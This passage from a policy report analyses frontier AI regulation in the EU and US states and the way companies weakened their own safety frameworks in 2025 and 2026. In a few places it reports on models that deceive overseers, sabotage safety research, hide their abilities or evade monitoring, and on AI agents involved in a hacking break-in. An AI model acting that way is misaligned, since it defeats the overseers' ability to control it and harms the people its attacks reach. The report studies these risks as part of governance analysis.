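Critics have accused the Code's drafters both of giving companies too much and of asking too much of them. The argument that industry influenced the text rests partly on changes made during drafting. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for the most advanced models, but the final version has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments, but some of it weakened the text. The draft had a separate commitment not to retaliate against staff who report dangers, whereas the final Code mentions non-retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture. The chairs reply that they had to make difficult trade-offs within legal limits and took comments from civil society and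 independent experts as well as companies. The rights for outside evaluators support the chairs' reply, since companies dictating the text would probably not have included a promise that none of them had made.

Meta and the US administration both complained that the Code was burdensome, and the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. But the Code's requirements largely match what leading developers already did, smaller companies can file less detailed reports, and a company that dislikes the Code may show compliance in another way. That last option helps less if non-signatories face closer scrutiny. The Code's own chairs urged the Commission to update the training threshold of 10^25 operations. It caught only a handful of models when the Act passed, but they cited estimates that it would catch hundreds within a few years. They argued that heavy duties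 for companies far behind the leaders would add cost without addressing the most serious dangers.

### The five questions

1. Did the practice come before the rule? Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and some outside testing did. EU lawmakers were already negotiating rules for general-purpose models when Anthropic published the first framework, however, so it was not free of legal pressure. The fixed incident deadlines and the evaluators' right to publish came with the Code.

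2. Do developers outside the rule behave differently? Meta is outside the Code but inside the Act, which makes it a poor test of the law's effect. Its written policy resembles those of several signatories. A better comparison would be a developer that sells nothing in Europe.

3. Whose wording did the others copy? The drafters took the thresholds from the companies and the order of the steps from risk-management standards. They also used developers' jargon, such as a "helpful-only" model, meaning a version without its usual refusals. METR then turned the Code back into a template for companies.

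4. Does the practice hold when it is costly? The summer of 2026 gives a mixed answer. OpenAI and Anthropic reported incidents that embarrassed them, but the Commission found their reports incomplete and learned of some cases from the press. Whether either company would delay a profitable release because the Code required it remains unknown.

5. What happens when the pressure ends? It has grown since August 2026, so nobody can yet tell. EU lawmakers have postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and later but left the duties for general-purpose models in force. The first change may come from European standards, which would give companies another recognised way to comply.

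## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois

In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer writes and publishes its own safety framework and is then legally required to follow it. The state can punish a company for breaking its own rules but has little say over how strict those rules are. This power is narrower than that of European officials, who can tell a developer that its precautions are too weak.

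California's law, SB 53, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. He called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, but the most demanding duties in SB 315 begin a year later.

### From a company policy to a legal duty

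SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), limits this to incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. The list does not include harmful manipulation, the fourth risk in the European Code.

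A large developer's framework has to describe how the company "approaches" ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluation, the security of model weights, and dangers from models that only its own staff use. This wording gives companies a lot of discretion. For example, a developer has to describe how it approaches using outside evaluators, but the law does not specify what the evaluators must test or how much access they need.

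When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and any role outsiders played in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The law forbids retaliation against staff who work on these risks and report a danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting. A large developer that fails to follow its framework, omits a required report or misleads the public faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to recover.

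*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, explains the reasoning behind this design. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design precautions and disclose their evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The law is also meant to produce evidence that legislators can use to write later rules. Singer, Ziosi and their colleagues consider it a critical first step, but want California to build up its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

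The group has close ties to the companies and government bodies it writes about. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the state-commissioned study that first proposed "trust but verify" and has since joined Anthropic. Another writer now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Normative pressure, as DiMaggio and Powell describe it, works through careers like these.

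| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | The same | The same |
| Developers with the full duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | The same | The same |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
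| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, with an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

The training threshold is ten times the European one. In California, a developer above that threshold but below the revenue limit doesn't need a framework, but must publish basic facts about its models, report incidents and avoid misleading statements. Illinois's audit requirement is the largest difference between the three laws, and Latham & Watkins finds nothing like it in California or New York. The Illinois reporting times in the table come from Tech Jacks Solutions, which took them from the bill before the governor signed it.

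Dougherty (2026) reported that legislators estimate the three states make up roughly 40% of the US AI market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers sell the same models everywhere.

### What changed in January 2026

When California's legislators required developers to publish safety frameworks in SB 53, they acknowledged that the major developers had already made this an industry best practice. They justified the law by saying that some developers' reporting was too thin or inconsistent.

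| Duty under SB 53 | The position before 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Twelve companies had done so |
| Publish risk assessments with a new model | Common in model cards, with gaps such as xAI's Grok 4 |
| Follow the framework | A promise without a penalty |
| Explain material changes within 30 days | Left to each company |
| Send the state summaries of internal risks | No fixed duty |
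| Report critical incidents within 15 days | General promises to share information |

The first two rows mostly describe existing practice. The law accepts an ordinary model card as the required report if it contains the required information. The last two rows would require companies to do something new, but the public cannot see whether they do it, because both the incident reports and the internal risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents once a year, starting in January 2027.

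Anthropic, which had endorsed SB 53, made the clearest visible change. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published its Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. California could enforce this framework, but Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes it as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, because it defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them.

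Gallagher relies on monitoring by the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter rules, and a more sympathetic reader might find more substance in the new document. But a law that enforces companies' promises without setting a minimum standard can weaken those promises. Before 2026, a company that broke an ambitious promise got some bad press. Under SB 53, breaking a promise in the legal document can also violate the law, so a cautious lawyer will advise making fewer promises.

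The Anthropic example does not show what other developers did. A proper before-and-after test would compare every large developer's late-2025 framework with its successor, and would also require the confidential reports.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation of violating SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said the framework required safeguards at that level in case the model deceived its overseers, sabotaged safety research or hid its abilities. The group said OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

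OpenAI denied breaking the law, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it needed the extra safeguards only if strong hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on indirect tests and its own experts' opinion. OpenAI also called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

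The critics disputed both the reading and the evidence. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode did not find the wording ambiguous, and according to Gallagher, neither did the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz or the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. The group added that if the text was unclear, OpenAI should have corrected it before the release.

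SB 53 gives a company a defence if it made a misleading statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. The law provides no such defence for failing to follow the company's safety framework. OpenAI might therefore have a defence for what it said about its compliance if it was sincere, but a court would still have to decide what the framework required.

No court did so in the months that followed. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Only that office can sue for the penalty, so a company's own reading of its framework stands unless the office acts.

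A single penalty is also far smaller than the gain from skipping a safety step in the worked example above, though a court might count several violations. The law's main sanction is probably the embarrassment of an official finding, which requires an attorney general willing to seek one. In February 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "beefing up" his office's expertise in AI, according to The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

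### The limits of an incident report

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 raised the question again. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the OpenAI model involved seemed to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. At that level, the framework calls for stronger safeguards before development continues.

The attack also exposed a gap in the reporting rules. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two involve death or bodily injury, and a third requires actual harm from a catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage can only fall under the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk. This excludes behaviour in a test designed to provoke it. A developer could dispute nearly every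 part of this definition rather than report an incident.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws allow a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 itself offers only a penalty. (The unfair competition law also covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it.)

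The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring, learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and obstructed the inquiry. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the charge that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few dozen redacted messages. In CBS News's *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says that it investigated openly, cooperated with Bonta's office and is being singled out for a problem that every major developer has found. If the state needed subpoenas to learn what had happened, the reports that SB 53 requires from companies had not given it enough information.

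### Rewriting the framework

A company can also change a commitment it finds inconvenient. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days of making the change. A company could therefore work under looser rules for a month before anyone outside knew. The state does not have to approve the change, and the law sets no minimum standard for the framework.

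New York's amended law takes the same publish-and-explain approach. Illinois adds an annual audit, but *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company could therefore pass by weakening its framework and then following it. Gallagher makes this objection to auditing in general, and expects that Anthropic would pass an audit against its compliance framework because the framework requires so little. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document separate from the legal compliance framework.

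Companies also have some control over when they must report. SB 53 calls for a new risk report when a developer substantially modifies a model, but lets the developer explain in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. Google's Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on reasoning, shows how much can depend on that decision. In February 2026 an updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that it had carried out additional ones. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

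There is a reasonable case for letting companies revise their frameworks. Dean Ball, the adviser to the Carnegie group who later joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best precautions, so a law that prescribes little may be an advantage. Fixed rules would also keep bad tests in use. But these arguments don't support letting companies loosen a rule before announcing the change. Companies would be just as free to improve their tests if they had to give short notice before a weaker rule took effect.

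### How the laws copied one another

The bill that the New York legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than the law that will take effect. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments of early 2026 replaced much of the text with language from California's law. They removed the ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, but kept New York's 72-hour reporting deadline.

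Illinois then based its law "in significant part" on the other two, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Copying therefore lowered one state's requirements and gave another a base to which it added the audit. A similar bill in Utah, with the same thresholds and a 15-day reporting deadline, passed a state House committee without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote to a leading state senator that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which died in the state senate. The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it.

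All three laws let developers meet some state requirements by following federal rules instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a state agency must first decide that a federal law or guidance document is at least roughly as strict as the state's requirement. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal version, and it breaks state law if it fails to do so. In California and New York this applies only to incident reports, but in Illinois it also covers frameworks and audits. The clauses spare companies duplicate work and make it harder to argue in court that state and federal rules conflict. California's law, SB 53, also bars the state's cities and counties from making new frontier AI safety rules.

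### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the study of cooperation between developers discussed above, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed a different division of labour, which they call regulatory markets. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate for a given type of accident, and licenses private bodies that compete to find the best technical methods of achieving it. Each developer must pay one of these bodies to oversee it. The government monitors the private bodies and can withdraw their licences.

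Unlike the three state laws, this would separate the company that follows the rules from the body that writes them. Gallagher compares it with US financial accounting, where a private board of experts writes the standards under the supervision of a federal regulator. The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient overseer. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent that by measuring results, but it cannot measure how many catastrophes an overseer has prevented. An overseer that let its clients take a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe every year would probably go many years without one.

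Two California bills contain parts of this idea. SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over harm. This is close to Clark and Hadfield's licensing system, except that certification would have been optional. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, dealt only with auditors. It would have required them to enrol with a state agency and avoid conflicts of interest, but left the content of the standards open. Illinois will need such auditors by 2028. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has complained that the profession does not yet exist and has no agreed methods or qualifications.

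### Congress and pre-emption

Congress can override (pre-empt) state laws by passing its own, but by early December 2026 it had not done so for frontier AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for certain broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws by implication. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. EPIC, a privacy group, denies that the president or the Commission has the power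 to displace state law.

The main bill comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the override. The version they introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, uses the states' threshold of 10^26 operations. One clause would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the core of the three state laws.

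On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would turn this clause into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. She had not published the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The elections that month had strengthened her position. Democrats won majorities in both houses and take control in January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

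*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate held in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, said that differing state rules are a heavy burden, particularly for small businesses. This complaint is reasonable for AI laws in general but much weaker against these three, which share most of their text and reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Fiefia replied that states can try out different approaches, and that a three-year freeze would be "a lifetime in AI". But he thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. So even a defender of the states would accept a federal rule in the area these laws cover, and the dispute is over how strict it should be and whether a state may go further.

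### The five questions

1. Did the practice come before the rule? Frameworks and published risk assessments did, although some of the later frameworks appeared after California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The regular summaries of internal risks and the fixed reporting deadline came with the law.

2. Do developers outside the rule behave differently? State borders provide no useful comparison, because people in Utah use the same models as people in California. A developer that trains a very large model on less than $500 million of revenue would be a better one, since it needs no framework under SB 53. If such companies publish one anyway, the law is probably adding little.

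3. Whose wording did the others copy? California took thresholds, safeguards and model cards from the developers. New York and Illinois then took much of their text from California, and the FRONTIER Act shares its training threshold. An industry practice has thus become the template for state law and perhaps for federal law.

4. Does the practice hold when it is costly? OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its critics believed its framework required, and offered a reading of the text under which it had complied. Anthropic reduced the possible cost in advance by giving the state a less demanding document. Neither case involves a company that clearly gave up a profitable release because SB 53 required it.

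5. What happens when the pressure ends? The pressure from California grew during 2026, with an investigation and a lawsuit. A federal law that displaced the state rules without replacing them would provide the test, but after the November elections a federal floor is more likely.

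## Companies loosen their own rules, 2025 and 2026

California can punish a developer for breaking its published safety framework but cannot stop the developer from weakening the framework. By early 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which wrote the first three frameworks, had all made some of their promises depend on how careful their competitors were. These conditions let a careful company avoid losing customers when its caution would prevent little harm, but a company that simply wants to release a product sooner can use the same justification.

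### Exceptions for careless competitors

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. It announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it "may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would do so only if it first confirmed rigorously that the risks had changed, acknowledged the adjustment publicly, concluded that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and kept its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

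Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders can see whether it has happened. The condition about overall risk is weaker than it looks. Suppose one company's model refuses 60% of requests for help with a weapon, while OpenAI's refuses 95%. An attacker who can use the first model gains little if OpenAI's refusals fall to 70%, so OpenAI could make that change and still be the more protective of the two. A third company could reason the same way. The exception would keep OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI and others could still lower their safeguards most of the way to that developer's level.

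Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew criticism at the time, as did another change in the same revision, which made it voluntary to test whether a model could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the revision followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

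Anthropic originally took the opposite position. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) wrote that it was not acceptable for its models to pose a catastrophic risk even if other companies' models did, because of the danger of a "race to the bottom". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

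Anthropic widened the exception in October 2024. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent precautions and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. OpenAI added an exception in April 2025 that did not require it to lobby. The three changes came within about six months. The companies may have imitated one another, or they may have had the same idea separately because they were worried about the same competitors.

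### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy sorted precautions into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with higher levels for more dangerous models. The company promised "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could put the matching precautions in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government support for such policies, called this promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

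By May 2025 Anthropic's policy specified more precisely when training had to stop. ASL-3 required strong defences against misuse and against theft by attackers other than the most capable states. During training, staff would compare a new model with an existing one that needed ASL-3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was in place. The policy's opening still contained the broader promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

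Anthropic had already loosened the policy in smaller ways. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May it decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that someone who wanted help with a weapon was more likely to trick a model into giving it than to steal the model, and that few employees could carry out a theft. But it changed the standard shortly before it had to meet it, as it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time later that month.

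### Old and new wording

Anthropic rewrote its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* for version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of what other companies do from what it recommends to the whole industry.

| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| General promise | No training or release of models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | Company plans, plus industry recommendations that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone |
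| Pausing | Pause training if the model needs ASL-3 security that is not yet in place | Delay a "highly capable" model if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all close competitors are careful |
| Careless competitors | Anthropic may lower its safeguards, but must admit the overall risk and lobby for regulation | No duty to delay; if Anthropic relies on the comparison, it must explain it and report its lobbying |
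| Weapons help for people with basic training | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better for chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do |
| Weapons help for expert teams | ASL-4 expected, but not yet defined | ASL-3 across more uses; stronger protection only recommended |
| Automated AI research | One threshold at the work of a junior researcher, another at a dramatic acceleration of progress | Only the second threshold, with public goals in place of a required security level |
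| Public reporting | Summaries of test and safeguard reports with a release | A report on overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside review | A yearly check on procedures | The same check, plus a review of some risk reports |

The duty to delay in version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applies only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Being able to help a novice make a weapon is not enough to meet that definition, although it does require ASL-3 safeguards.

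If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic were eight months ahead and needed a year to make the model safe, it would have to wait less than eight months and could then continue with unfinished safeguards. The leading team in the race modelled by Armstrong and colleagues also takes precautions only as far as its lead allows.

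Anthropic has a second duty to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or will soon have them, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic must then match their precautions before it continues. A single careless competitor removes this duty, so the least careful developers can determine whether Anthropic has to wait. Yet Anthropic justifies the new policy partly by warning that, if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

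A third commitment could tighten Anthropic's precautions. If a competitor introduces a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

Anthropic also changed how it handles doubt. Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold. In 2026, its duty to delay begins only when it has good evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it will often lack such evidence and have to use its judgement. As Williams and Freund put it, Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection that it could lower if others were careless. It now starts lower and promises to go higher only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

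### Roadmaps, risk reports and reviewers

Anthropic added two regular publications to make up for the promises it removed. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, safeguards, policy and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). One goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of sabotage by staff or models. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because it cannot meet it.

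In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had achieved two of the goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. The first goal was easy, because a company can launch a project whether or not the project works, but Anthropic replaced it with more detailed goals.

The second publication, a Risk Report, covers every publicly released model and any internal model that adds significant risk, including one that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human direction. It must describe the dangers, test results and safeguards, and explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. If Anthropic's case for continuing depends heavily on other companies posing similar dangers, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, its outside oversight body, must approve the report.

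Anthropic guarantees a full outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out so much that a reader could not judge the risk. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see a nearly complete version of the report and can publish criticism of the company. These are good terms, but Anthropic said in February that none of its models required such a review yet. Version 3.2 improved the arrangement in April by giving the Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

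Later versions kept the main change. Version 3.1 states that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, but this does not commit the company to pausing. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, repeats the argument about competitors word for word. It also includes a revised threshold for help with novel weapons. In February, a model reached this threshold if it could significantly help an expert team. By July, it had to be able to replace a scarce specialist, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. Anthropic had revised the threshold in May to "better track the threat model of concern", but the newer version also appears harder to reach.

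### Anthropic's case for the change

When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said the old rules had succeeded in pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly failed because the tests were inconclusive. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

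Anthropic also said it had expected governments to help with precautions that no company could manage alone, but that they had moved slowly and now put competitiveness and growth first. Without their help, it said, the higher safety levels might be impossible to reach. Its example was Security Level 5, a standard from the research organisation RAND that is meant to stop the most capable state hackers and that RAND calls "currently not possible". But according to Williams and Freund, the protection Anthropic moved from its commitments to its recommendations was roughly equal to Level 4. The fact that Level 5 is not currently possible does not show that Level 4 is out of reach, though Level 4 may well be very expensive.

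Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. There is some evidence that this was becoming a practical problem. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for doing a junior researcher's work, but that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and subjective. The new policy dropped that threshold. Reaching it would not necessarily have forced a pause, because Anthropic already had ASL-3 security for some models, but Anthropic would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the dangers from disloyal models to an acceptable level. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

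Anthropic's main argument for changing the promise is about competitors. It fears a situation in which its own pause would leave the field to reckless developers. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it changed the promise because it expected that it would.

### The critics' answer

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either paused when necessary, which would have meant falling behind, or used the exception for careless competitors, which would have tempted it to understate the risk its own model added. The third option was to drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer this one because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise a company will not keep. They had never thought a pause likely, and they point out that no existing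 safeguard became weaker.

Williams and Freund's objections are still substantial. The pledge made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and a real pause would have shown governments that the danger was serious. Admitting in a long report that the risk is high will not have the same effect. Many people had understood the old promise as firm, and Anthropic had not corrected them, so they may trust its new promises less. Other companies may also copy the retreat without publishing similar reports. Williams and Freund add that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should campaign harder for regulation. They also suggest promises that it could have kept on its own, such as minimum spending on the roadmap's goals or a board vote before it releases very capable models.

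Anthropic's own account suggests that an unrealistic promise can have an effect before it comes due, contrary to what the case for dropping it assumes. Anthropic says its old policy made staff develop safeguards faster by making them a condition of launching a model. A threat to delay a product can change how a company spends its money even if the delay never happens. A roadmap goal creates less pressure because a company that misses it can still launch the model and faces only some embarrassment.

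### Why one rule goes and another stays

Anthropic's argument about competitors does not explain which promises it kept, because the same reasoning applies to both pauses and filters. If another company sells a model without filters, a would-be attacker can use that model, and Anthropic's filters prevent less harm. Anthropic could therefore have made its filters depend on what competitors do, but it promised to maintain them regardless.

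Cost explains the difference better. Anthropic had already built the ASL-3 filters and describes their cost to the company as reasonable. The cost of a pause has no obvious limit because it grows with every month that competitors keep selling, as the higher price of the safety step did in the cost model. Blame probably matters too. If Claude helped someone make a weapon, Anthropic would face lawsuits and bad press, even if another model would have given the same help. A pause is meant to reduce the total risk from the industry, and nobody would blame Anthropic alone for that risk.

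A company's own rules therefore seem to last longest where the burden of following them is known and they protect the company. They are less reliable where the burden is open-ended and the benefit goes mostly to others, which is also where the public needs them most. The law did not prevent Anthropic from loosening its rules, because the company meets its legal duties through a separate compliance document.

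### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, grades the leading companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), outside experts judged nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used public material and information that companies supplied, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The grades follow the American university scale, from F (0 points) to A (4 points).

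The table compares the 2026 grades with those from July 2025. The 2026 grades come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), and the 2025 grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) |
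| xAI | D (1.23) | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two most recent editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed commitments to pause. They called the industry's turn to military uses of AI between 2024 and 2026 an emerging risk.

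The three leaders scored slightly higher than a year before, although the reviewers thought that each had weakened one of its most important promises. This can happen because the total covers six areas, so points gained for new reports may offset points lost for a weakened commitment. A ranking is even less sensitive when companies loosen their rules together, since Anthropic can drop its pledge and remain first if its competitors are no stricter.

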